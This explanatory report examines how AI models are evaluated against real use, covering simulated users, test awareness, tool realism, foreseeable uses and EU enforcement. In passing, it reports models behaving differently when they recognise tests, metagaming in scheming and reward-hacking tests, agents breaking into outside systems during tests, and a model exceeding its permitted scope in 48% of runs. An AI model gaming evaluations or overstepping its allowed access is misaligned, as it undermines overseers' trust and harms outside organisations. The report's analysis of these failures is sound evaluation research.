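Evaluators can have a second model play the user. They give it a character, a goal and some facts to reveal, then let the two models talk. This allows thousands of conversations overnight for the cost of the computing. In the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, however, conversations with simulated patients did not predict the trouble that real people had with the same chatbots. A model playing a patient may describe symptoms more clearly than a frightened person would, or be better at recognising the right diagnosis in a long answer.

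Studies with human participants avoid that problem, but they need many people when the effect is small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two success rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about this many people:

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If a new version of the office assistant raised users' success from 60% to 80%, about 80 people per group would be enough to detect the improvement. If it raised success from 70% to 75%, the company would need about 1,250 per group. The company could reasonably save studies that large for products in which a small difference matters, such as a triage tool. User studies are also slow, so the models may be out of date by the time the results appear, as they were in the medical trial.

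The choice of participants can also bias the result. In the March edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic found that conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed if the user had signed up at least six months earlier. The difference was still 3 to 4 points after adjusting for the task and other factors, though the exact figures are uncertain because Claude judged what counted as success. Experienced users may have learned to write better requests, or people who got poor results may have stopped using Claude. If a company recruits its most loyal customers for a test, the results will probably overstate how well the model works for other users.

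In a field test, people use a product in its normal surroundings or something close to them. NIST's programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), launched in 2024, combines field tests with tests of the model's claimed abilities and red-teaming, in which people try to make the application break its rules. Its pilot scenarios included a meal planner and an assistant that discusses television series without giving away the plot. An evaluator who uses all three kinds of test on one application can learn whether a rule that holds in a prepared test also holds when people chat normally. But a volunteer who asks for a meal plan does not have to cook or eat it, so the stakes are lower than in real life.

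The Penda Health study involved real patients, and no test of the model alone could have shown its effect on clinicians' errors. But few developers could run a study that large before every release, and a trial with real patients is acceptable only after cheaper tests have shown that the product is reasonably safe.

### Measuring whether people are better off

*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) argues that evaluators should measure what happens to the people who use a system, rather than the quality of its output. It reviews 28 deployments in education, healthcare, software and law and finds three recurring problems. Evaluators measured what was convenient instead of what mattered. In one case, code passed its tests but nearly 40% of the solutions had security flaws. Evaluators also mistook good results with AI help for lasting ability, and they reported averages that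 hid failures for particular groups, such as Black patients whom a health programme enrolled too rarely.

The review concentrates on deployments with documented problems, so these cases show that such failures happen in several fields, but not how common they are. Some of the systems were not generative AI, such as a hospital model for predicting sepsis that missed 67% of sepsis cases.

Mondal and Bhardwaj call the missing quantity utility, and define it as a change in what a person is able to do:

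U = C_after − C_before

C is a list of measurements for one kind of user with one goal in one setting. These can include the quality of decisions, how much the person remembers and how safe the work is. Keeping the measurements separate prevents a gain in speed from hiding a loss of safety. The starting point, C_before, can be either the person's ability before ever using the system or their ability without help at the same moment.

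An AI assistant can appear helpful or harmful depending on the baseline used. Suppose a junior programmer scores 60 on a set of tasks before getting an assistant. Six months later, the programmer scores 80 with the assistant and 55 without it. The assistant provides 25 points of immediate help (80 − 55), but as training it has left the programmer 5 points worse off (55 − 60). If similar programmers without an assistant improved to 70 through practice, the loss is 15 points (55 − 70). A before-and-after comparison would miss that 15-point loss, so the framework also includes comparing people who work with and without AI.

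To make such measurements affordable, Mondal and Bhardwaj propose three instruments:

- A structured protocol, which an organisation files before deployment. It states whose results the organisation will measure, when, and against what comparison, so nobody can switch to a more flattering measure later.
- Simulated users with a specific role and situation, such as a junior developer close to a deadline. They would estimate in days what might otherwise take months of fieldwork.
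- Cheap substitute measures, calculated only from cases that match a particular kind of user and goal. Developers could use these for everyday decisions.

The simulators and substitute measures both have to be checked against the real results collected under the protocol. Mondal and Bhardwaj use this requirement to answer the objection that simulated users may share the blind spots of the system under test, and they add that simulators should never certify a product by themselves. The requirement is sound, but it means these cheaper methods can be trusted only after someone has paid for an expensive study. The checks may also need repeating when a new model changes how people work.

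So far the instruments are only proposals. The main example, a coding assistant for 5,000 engineers that helps senior staff and harms junior staff, uses invented figures. Mondal and Bhardwaj respond to complaints about the cost of better evaluation by comparing it with the cost of the harm it would prevent. That argument is persuasive for a hospital but much less so for a recipe app. They accept that ordinary benchmarks are adequate for tracking abilities when little is at stake.

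### When a model can tell that it is being tested

A model can recognize that it is being tested even when the tasks are realistic. OpenAI notes that this awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested. They showed complete records of its work to a separate copy of the model and asked that copy whether each record came from a test or from real use. They also searched the model's written reasoning for "metagaming", or thinking about how somebody would oversee or score its behaviour.

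| Source of the record | Classified as a test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals) | 99.99% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task properly) | 100% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench coding problems | 100% | 29.06% |
| AIME mathematics questions | 99.93% | 1.46% |

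The clues that a conversation was an evaluation were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations that the model mistook for evaluations came from users who were informally testing it or wanted help with schoolwork.

Tests of honesty or restraint are more easily distorted than tests of ability when a model recognises them, because it could behave well only while being tested. A model that knows it is sitting a mathematics exam still has to find the answer, and reasoning about oversight was rare in those exams. In the scheming tests, however, GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real use. A low rate of bad behaviour in those tests is therefore weak evidence about how the model would behave when it sees no sign of a test.

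Replayed conversations look real largely because most of their text is real. This also limits what they can test, because almost nobody asks ChatGPT to guard a power station or gives it a chance to copy its own parameters. Evaluators have to invent such situations, and models recognise invented situations most easily. The measurements also depend on the model's written reasoning. If a future model recognised a test without writing that it had, the second column of figures would stay low while the problem got worse.

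### When realistic access causes real harm

The more an agent can do in a test, the more damage it can cause. An evaluator could connect a new agent to live systems to see whether it leaks data or deletes files, but the test itself might then cause that damage. Without that access, the agent may behave differently or fail at tasks it could do in a real product.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four real examples of this danger from that year, in which Claude models entered outside organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. This is the opposite of the problem with GPT-5.2, which recognised tests as tests. Telling a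 model that a test is simulated may make it act less cautiously, so the instruction cannot replace a secure barrier.

In October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This protects outsiders but makes the evaluations less realistic. An agent that books travel or researches suppliers works on live websites, which change without notice, reject requests and contain misleading text. A saved copy of the web includes some of this, but it cannot respond to what the agent does.

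Williams and colleagues tried to recover some of the realism by having another model imitate the tools. When the agent under test runs a command or opens a file, the imitator writes the response the real tool would probably have given. They used about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees working with Codex. With no extra information, the imitation was poor. A model asked to pick the real record from a pair chose the imitation only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the imitator the original record, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to some network services. The judging model then chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

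Read-only access prevents an agent from changing a live system but can still expose confidential data, so evaluators have to decide what the imitator may look up. The imitation is probably least reliable when the new agent does something its predecessor never tried, because the original record contains no similar step to copy. The 120,000 records came only from sessions for which OpenAI had the complete state of the code. A company testing an agent that works across email, calendars and customers' databases would have much more to reconstruct.

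## Why is it hard to anticipate how a model will be used?

Even if evaluators copy a product's tools and files perfectly, they can test only the uses they thought to include. Developers miss some uses because nobody could have known about them, and others because they can't see customers' work or didn't look.

### A model has no fixed list of tasks

A general-purpose model may need only a new prompt to take on a new task. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) gives a sense of how many uses are possible. It classifies AI products by eight features, such as field, users and type of output, each with between 16 and 32 possible values, which allows about 59 billion combinations. Most make no sense, but a developer that ruled out all but one in a million would still have about 59,000 to test.

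Misuses are especially hard to list in advance. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, explains that they often involve "repurposing language models in a very different environment" from the one the researchers had in mind. Anthropic described such a case in September 2026. According to IANS's *Iran‑linked operators used Claude AI to target US naval bases* (2026), an Iran-linked account used Claude to help build software that tracked US naval positions from public data, to compile "targeting handbooks", and to research known security flaws in ships' equipment.

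Programming, research and writing documents are ordinary uses of Claude. A developer that tested all three would have known that the model could do each part of this job, but not that somebody would combine them for this purpose. Anthropic shut the operation down. It is unclear whether the material played a role in any Iranian military action.

### Users find their own uses

A chat window accepts any request, so people can try a new use in seconds and continue if it helps. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. In the survey, 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (NPR, 2026) covers another survey, in which most children said they turned to chatbots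 for homework and when they felt stressed, lonely or anxious.

Some companies sell apps designed as companions, so users did not invent all of this themselves. The 33% is a share of people, so it doesn't show how many conversations are of this kind. But a developer that planned only for questions and answers would have missed something a third of these young people had done.

Companionship also needs a different kind of test, because it can develop over months and testing single replies covers very little of it. People who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but Gallup could not tell whether loneliness led them to AI or AI affected their social lives. To find out, a developer would have to follow users over time, probably in several countries. Almost half of the Australians with AI friends rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% of young people in Poland.

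### New tools arrive after release

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. About two weeks later, an outside programmer, Toran Bruce Richards, published Auto-GPT, which gave the model a goal, let it choose its own next steps and kept it running without waiting for human replies. Auto-GPT often got stuck in loops, so testing it then would have raised little concern. But later models did much better with similar scaffolding.

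A developer can allow for better scaffolding by adding a safety margin to its existing tests, but a new kind of use is harder to allow for. If somebody connects a model to a payment system, for example, the developer needs to know whether the model can be tricked into paying a false invoice, and it can't learn that by adjusting a coding score.

### Other companies change the model

Wang and colleagues point out that a company can fine-tune a general-purpose model without knowing how the original was built, and that the original developer may not know how or why anyone fine-tunes it. If the developer runs the model on its own computers, it can at least keep records of requests. Once it publishes the parameters, anyone can run the model privately, and the developer can't see how they use it.

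In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted Meta's Llama model for military intelligence work. Meta's terms banned military use, but the company had no technical way to enforce them on other people's machines. The reporters learned of the project from academic papers, and Meta might never have found out if the researchers hadn't published them.

Outsiders can study the modified models that people share openly. *Monet* (2026), for example, examines open image generators tailored for harmful services. A modified model that stays inside one organisation usually leaves no public evidence for outsiders to study.

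### Contracts and secrecy hide uses

A developer may not know how its model is being used, even when it has kept the parameters private. On 28 February 2026, a missile strike killed an estimated 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran. The Pentagon's targeting platform ran Claude. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026).

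Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that two months earlier, Anthropic had told a federal appeals court that it could not monitor its models or shut them down once the Pentagon had deployed them. The company had a reason to stress this, because the Pentagon had labelled it a supply chain risk, and a supplier that cannot interfere with military systems looks less risky. But Amodei's answer about Minab is consistent with that claim. The public has learned of some military uses only from the press. For example, the Wall Street Journal reported that Claude was used in the raid that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, according to OPB's *Anthropic sues the Trump administration over 'supply chain risk' label* (2026).

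Anthropic also told the court that the Pentagon could test the models before deploying them. In classified work, the customer may be the only one who can test a model for the way it will be used.

Ordinary business contracts cause a milder form of the problem. Some customers pay for the developer not to keep their requests, and privacy rules limit what its staff may read. These limits protect patients and trade secrets, so removing them to improve evaluations would often do more harm than good.

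### Future users differ from present ones

Usage records cover only people who already use a model. In the Gallup survey, nearly half of the young people in the United States, Britain and Canada had used AI a few times at most in the past month. Suppose 10% of existing users' requests to a chatbot are about health. If an equal number of new users join, are equally active, and make 40% of their requests about health, the overall share rises to 25%, even though no existing user has changed their habits. Sampling more of the earlier conversations would not have helped predict this increase.

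People also change what they ask when a model changes. Chatterji and colleagues found that messages about images and other media grew from about 2% of ChatGPT use to just over 7% in the year to July 2025, with a spike in April after OpenAI released better image generation. A sample of earlier conversations would have contained few image requests for testing the new feature, because the older tools gave people less reason to make them.

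### What developers overlook

Developers could have foreseen some of the uses they missed. *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool* (2023) discusses "failures of imagination", in which developers do not think of ways their system could fail or cause harm. It cites a survey about fairness in machine learning in which over half of respondents had found serious problems only after deployment.

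In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) compared the risks developers describe with harms that have occurred. They collected 461,181 model cards (documents that describe a model) from Hugging Face. Only 14% had a section on risks, and 96% of those sections were exact copies of others. The researchers used GPT-4o to sort the risks into categories, then compared them with risks collected from academic work and harms recorded in the AI Incident Database.

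| Category | Share of developers' listed risks | Share of researchers' listed risks | Share of recorded harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15% of recorded harms. Criminals have, for example, used deepfake videos to cheat immigrants in Canada. One developer's card for a video model listed the risk that it "outputs realistic faces", which is relevant to these scams but too vague to help anyone design a test.

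The gap between 4% and 22% does not mean that developers foresaw only a fifth of malicious uses, because a list that mentions fraud once and bias ten times still includes both. Most of the cards come from people who publish small or adapted models, so the figures may not apply to the largest companies. Still, developers had little excuse for giving fraud so little attention, since it is one of the oldest uses of communication technology.

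### What "reasonably foreseeable" means in EU law

Under the EU's General Product Safety Regulation, a product must be safe under normal or "reasonably foreseeable conditions of use", so manufacturers do not have to predict every use. The European Commission's Blue Guide, a handbook on product rules, describes such use as that which could result from lawful and readily predictable human behaviour. For instance, a company that makes a tool for professionals has to consider that amateurs may use it too.

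The AI Act applies the same idea to high-risk AI systems. Their providers must assess the risks of both the intended purpose and "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Such misuse is any use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. For example, the maker of a hospital triage tool should expect an overworked nurse to accept its suggestions without checking them, even if the instructions forbid it.

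This is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, which has no single intended purpose to depart from. For these models, the Act uses the phrase in its definition of systemic risk, which covers actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Reasonable foreseeability is usually an objective standard, but the Code's rule on other companies' products depends on what the Signatory knows.

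Foreseeing a kind of use is also much easier than predicting how common it will be. In 1966, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a simple chatbot that imitated a therapist. His secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Developers who released far more fluent chatbots in the 2020s could reasonably foresee that people would confide in them, though nobody could have calculated that 33% of young people would. A developer that tested for companionship would have met the legal standard on this point without knowing that number.

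The same standard will soon matter in compensation claims. New EU liability rules for software placed on the market after 9 December 2026 direct courts to consider a product's reasonably foreseeable use when deciding whether it is defective. Hindsight could distort that judgment, because a use that looks obvious in court may have been one of thousands that seemed possible at release. Dated records of the uses a developer considered, and its reasons for rejecting some of them, would help a court judge fairly what was foreseeable.

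### Listing uses in advance

In *ExploreGen*, Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to list uses of facial recognition. A simple request would have produced mostly well-known ones, so they gave the model 46 fields to consider, such as education and social media. For each use, GPT-4 had to describe the purpose, the capability involved, who would run the system and whom it would affect. It also sorted the uses into existing, upcoming and unlikely, and the researchers dropped the unlikely ones.

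The list included 96% of the uses that the researchers found in a separate review of the literature. About 12% of the listed uses, such as using facial recognition to identify illegal loggers, had no match in a search of 3 million papers. The 96% figure is the closest to a measured hit rate among these foresight methods, but many of the known uses may have been in GPT-4's training data, so the result shows that a language model can compile a thorough list of what people already do or discuss. To measure foresight, researchers would have to save a list before a model's release and later measure how much of the model's real use the list covered. Facial recognition is also a far narrower technology than a general-purpose model.

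Language models may also have blind spots. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment* (2024) compared the harms that models listed with those reported in the news, and found signs of bias in the leading models' lists. Smaller models fine-tuned on news reports captured a more diverse range of harms. But the news reports themselves seemed to leave out slower effects such as alienation and loss of agency.

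Tang and colleagues start from past failures instead. Their system, RiskLens, searches 2,034 recorded incidents for those most relevant to a new product. It scores each incident by adding up weighted matches on features such as users and field, along with the similarity between the incident's description and the product's. A language model judge preferred the system's choices to those of a generic baseline in 86.2% of comparisons, and in 85.3% when the products came from a later period. These figures do not show how often the selected incidents later occurred with the new product. The team also trained the system on relevance ratings from GPT-4o, so the judge and the system may favor similar incidents.

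Human panels can fill gaps in such systems. When 21 people familiar with AI tried RiskLens, their comments led the team to add 13 features, including ones that cover which vulnerable groups a product might affect and what safeguards it already has. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025) describes a broader approach called participatory foresight, which brings together different kinds of experts and members of the public to get a more realistic picture of a technology's effects.

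Members of the public also overlook some kinds of failure. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) gave 960 Americans scenarios about an imaginary chatbot, many of them adapted from real incidents. In one, the owner of a dog with diarrhoea asks for advice, and the chatbot recommends putting the dog down. Participants were widely aware of failures visible in the output, such as invented facts, but often unaware of problems that began earlier, such as how developers had collected their data. A panel like this is probably better at suggesting everyday uses than at finding hidden faults. The study tested whether people recognised failures that had mostly already happened, so it doesn't show how often they would predict failures correctly.

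Foresight exercises require few resources. They help most with three difficulties: a model can do too many tasks to list, people invent new uses, and developers fail to imagine some uses themselves. They cannot reveal what a particular customer does in secret. They also produce lists of possible uses without showing how common each will be.

### Testing without a list, and releasing in stages

Open-ended testing, in which people explore a model without a fixed set of tasks, can uncover unexpected abilities, and testers with good tools can try combinations that later products may use. But 50 testers who each hold 100 conversations a day for 20 days produce only 100,000 conversations, and the testers may have little in common with the eventual users. They could easily discover that a chatbot is good at comforting people, but not how many lonely teenagers would come to rely on it.

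A staged release adds real users a few at a time. OpenAI released GPT-2 this way in 2019, publishing progressively larger versions between February and November. When it released the largest, it explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that it had been watching public discussions for early signs of misuse. It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code or documentation that suggested anyone was building a tool for either.

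OpenAI acknowledged it could have missed misuse by skilled criminals or governments, who do not plan in public. It also thought GPT-2 still needed too much human supervision to produce convincing messages reliably, and that nobody could predict exactly when this would change. Months without observed misuse of one model were therefore weak evidence about the next. By 2020, GPT-3 could write news articles that people had difficulty telling from human-written ones, which its developers called "a concerning milestone".

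Staged release helps most with uses that people invent, because the developer can watch them appear while there are still few users. It is less helpful for anticipating what later adopters will do, since the people who sign up first are rarely typical. Developers also can't undo a stage once they have published the model's parameters. After releasing the smaller GPT-2 models, OpenAI could still have withheld the largest one, but it could not have recalled those already published.

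### Learning from incidents and testing again

Incident reports can cover uses that a developer's own records miss, because victims, journalists and researchers can describe harm from a modified or privately run model. The OECD's monitor, cited in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), recorded about 2,700 incidents and hazards in 2024 and 4,600 in 2025. It recorded more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026, a pace of about 6,900 a year. The monitor collects media reports, so the rise reflects some mixture of more harm, more use and more press attention.

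*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) warns that reporting bias may hide how common different harms are. Companies have little reason to publicise their own failures, and *RealHarm* (2025) notes that its collection lacks the ones they keep private. That project reviewed hundreds of possible incidents with text-based systems and ended up with only 68 fully documented examples. A small collection like this can suggest new tests, but developers should not use it to estimate how often incidents happen.

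Incident reports also come after the harm, and some harms never produce a clear incident. For example, a student who gradually stops learning to write is unlikely to appear in an incident database. Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* welcomed the Code's rules on monitoring and incident reporting, but asked for more detailed guidance on external evaluations before and after deployment. Without such evaluations, developers may learn about new uses mainly when those uses cause harm.

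Retesting is the best way to deal with tools that arrive late and users who change. The Code requires it when a change undermines the developer's case for release, but the developer first has to notice the change. The total variation distance used in the office assistant example could be one warning signal. If 5% of use has moved to different kinds of task, and the model's scores on its best and worst kinds are 30 points apart, the shift changes the average score by at most 1.5 points (0.05 × 30). A developer might reasonably wait for a larger shift before repeating an expensive test of general quality.

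That signal would miss a dangerous new use that makes up one request in a million, so a developer also needs a rule based on severity, such as retesting as soon as anyone connects the model to medical devices. Neither rule helps once the developer has published the model's parameters, because it cannot see the new use in its own records or make everyone install a safer version.

### Is matching tests to uses a waste of effort?

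A sceptic could conclude that developers should stop guessing at uses and spend the money on general tests and strong safeguards instead. They could argue that any list of uses will be incomplete at release and soon out of date, and that a polished set of realistic tests might give customers false confidence.

Even when a developer can't list every use of its model, a few kinds may account for most activity. In mid-2025, three kinds of use made up nearly 80% of messages on ChatGPT's personal plans. A developer that tested only those three well would have learned something about most of what its users did.

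A developer can also estimate how much it is missing. The mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing found a simple way to do this:

Share of use in kinds not yet seen ≈ n₁ / n

A developer can use a random sample of conversations to estimate how often people will use a model in ways that the sample missed. The estimate is the number of kinds of use that appear exactly once, divided by the number of conversations in the sample. If 200 kinds appear once in a sample of 10,000 conversations, about 2% of further conversations will belong to kinds missing from the sample. The result depends on how finely the developer divides the kinds, and it holds only while users and products stay the same. Still, it gives the developer a number to track from month to month.

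A small share of uses can cause most of the harm. Suppose a model is used a million times and fails once in every thousand uses. Common uses make up 99% of the total, and a failure there costs $20 on average. The other 1% are rare uses, where a failure costs $100,000. The common uses then cause 990 failures costing $19,800, while the rare uses cause 10 failures costing $1 million. Testing every common use would cover 99% of uses but only about 2% of the harm.

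Developers therefore need to choose some tests by how bad a failure could be. For these tests, they only need to recognise that a use is possible, not predict that it will happen.

The sceptic has a stronger case when the developer cannot see how its model is used, as when the model's parameters are published or it runs on classified networks. The developer then cannot estimate the mix of uses or the share it is missing, so it has to rely more on broad tests of dangerous abilities, with the model given good tools and its safeguards removed. The Iran-linked account used ordinary abilities for an unusual purpose. A developer could not have learned from such tests that someone would want to target naval bases, but it could have learned how much the model would help that person.

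## Do developers test this way, and who checks?

Some large developers test their models in conditions that resemble expected uses and publish part of the results. Outsiders can't tell how complete those tests are, because the fullest account is in the Model Reports, which go to the AI Office and not to the public.

### Who signed and who declined

Twenty-two companies, including xAI, have signed the Safety and Security chapter, which covers only models with systemic risk. The European Commission's list of signatories includes Fastweb and WRITER as well as Google and OpenAI, but doesn't show which companies have such a model. For many signatories, the commitment to match expected uses may have no practical effect yet.

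Meta is the best-known company to decline to sign the Code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, announced the decision in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act. DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list of signatories either, but that doesn't prove they refused, since new signatures can take time to appear.

### What the AI Office has done since August

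Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can fine a provider just for refusing a request for information. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For providers with a turnover below €500 million, the higher limit is €15 million, so a provider with a turnover of €100 million could in principle be fined 15% of it.

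By early December, the known enforcement steps were all requests for information. Mätzler reports that the AI Office sent the first requests on 24 August, with extra questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reports that the requests went to dozens of companies. They covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Office also set up a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for downstream providers. That channel could help with a weakness of the Code, which doesn't require downstream providers to tell a model's developer how they use it.

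The Commission's tone hardened after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests. In September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that the Office had asked about security, external evaluation and "monitoring how models are used". *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) adds that the two companies had volunteered documents, which the Office found insufficient. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission also wanted to know how the companies had changed their risk assessments since the incidents.

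Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or January (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents, a question that Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raises. The Act exempts research, and the models were still being tested when they escaped. But Article 55 requires providers to assess risks from developing a model, and an agent that breaks into another company during development seems to be such a risk. If the exemption applies, the Commission will have little power over what a model does inside the company that built it until the model goes on sale.

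An investigation could also make tests less realistic, because a developer that fears a fine for an accident during a test might stop giving the agent real tools. The Commission could reduce that risk by penalising missing barriers and poor supervision rather than the decision to give an agent real tools.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclose

Both companies publish a system card, a long document about tests and safeguards, with each major model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out in September, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 came out in June. The table compares the two releases, with a few details from later cards and the companies' announcements.

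| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tested configuration the released one? | Not always: one comparison used an older model without its production safeguards | Not always: Anthropic measured alignment on Mythos 5 and inferred it for Fable 5 |
| Tools and scaffolding | Tests of agents, including realistic work environments and a broken search tool | The effort setting for a long agent task |
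| Use of real-world material | Internal coding sessions and cases flagged by users | Early customers' own tests |
| Results with and without safeguards | Separate parts on capabilities and safeguards in the GPT-6.2 card | One model released in two configurations |
| Differences from real use | Measurements of how the model reasons about being tested | Greater uncertainty after the security incidents |

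These entries show some of what each company has disclosed. A company may also have run a test and described it only in its Model Report, or kept the result to itself, so a missing result is not evidence that nobody ran the test. A heading in a system card also doesn't show that the test was good.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are configurations of the same model, and Fable 5 is for general use. Anthropic found a low level of misaligned behaviour, such as deception or cooperation with misuse, in Mythos 5 and expected Fable 5 to be similar because the underlying model is the same. That is a reasonable inference about the model's own tendencies, but customers also get the safeguards around it. According to Anthropic's changelog, one of Fable 5's safeguards can pass requests about developing advanced language models to an older Opus model.

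Suppose a company uses Fable 5 for this kind of development and the safeguard diverts 40% of its requests to the Opus model. If Fable 5 handles 80% of requests well and the Opus model 55%, the company will get good results on 70% (0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 55). Someone who tested Fable 5 without the safeguard would have expected 80%. Anthropic also changed this safeguard soon after release and revised the card on 11 June, two days after publishing it. A customer who read only the first version would have had the wrong description of the product.

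OpenAI's most striking result has a similar problem. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model exceeds its permitted scope when a task is very hard or impossible. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time "without production safeguards", while Astra never did. The comparison doesn't specify whether Astra also ran without safeguards. Readers would need to know that, and the number of runs, to tell how much of the improvement came from the model.

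Scaffolding can also account for part of an improvement. OpenAI updated the software around its coding agent, Codex, when it released Astra, and reports that the two changes together make the agent 1.9 times as fast on a test of web tasks. Customers who connect Astra to their own software can't assume the same gain. The computing budget matters too. Anthropic first wrote in its card that Fable 5 did best at "max effort" on Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending business. It then corrected this to "high effort", so customers who bought the largest budget would have paid more for a worse result.

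OpenAI's card has a section on forecasting misbehaviour by replaying the company's own Codex traffic, the method that Williams and colleagues developed. This covers an expected use, because the Code counts a developer's own work with its model. But OpenAI's programmers know the tool unusually well and are allowed to do things that a bank's employees are not, so the forecast may not hold for customers. The card also reports how often Astra invents facts in cases that users had flagged, but those cases, like OpenAI's challenging prompts, can't show how common the fault is.

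Both companies also let customers try a model before its release. OpenAI's announcement, for example, includes praise from the makers of Devin, a coding agent. These trials use a real product's scaffolding, which the developer may not be able to reproduce. However, the developer chooses which comments to print and has little reason to include a negative one.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates capabilities from safeguards, which makes it easier to ask how dangerous the model would be if the safeguards failed. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) lists parts on jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and on real-time safeguards. OpenAI also published a set of evaluations, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), for an October update to two smaller models. A developer that retests after each update is less likely to rely on results for a version that customers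 no longer use.

The companies also acknowledge that their tests differ from real use. OpenAI's Astra card covers metagaming during both training and evaluation. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic refers to its "increased uncertainty" after the incidents in its cybersecurity tests and links to an August Risk Report, which is redacted in its public version. Anthropic has good reason to hide details that would help an attacker, but outsiders can't check whether it redacted only those details.

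Google, another signatory, said in September that a Gemini model had entered three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). The model had found information online and guessed passwords that it treated as within the test's scope. Together, the incidents are good evidence that three leading developers test agents with powerful tools, but they don't show that the tests cover most of what customers do with those agents, and they provide no evidence about smaller signatories.

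### METR's version of a compliant framework

The Code leaves each company to write its own safety framework. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template written from the point of view of an imaginary developer. It is based mainly on the Code's Safety and Security chapter, but METR warns that it may not fully comply with the Code and is not necessarily METR's idea of a good framework.

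The template commits the developer to light tests at set points during development and full evaluations at others, and to strong elicitation, external validity, open-ended testing and safety margins. In the template, "affordances" means "potential deployment contexts", which include tool use, lack of oversight, the number of users and interactions with other AI systems. A developer using the template would therefore have to think about products when choosing which risks to examine, before designing any tests.

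Its risk tiers, however, mostly depend on the best a model can do. The cyber tier begins when a model with good elicitation can succeed half the time at attack problems that would take a typical human expert eight hours. One condition for the loss-of-control tier is that the model more than doubles the speed of machine learning researchers. A developer could measure that only by watching researchers work, because METR's own study of programmers showed how unreliable people's impressions of their own speed can be.

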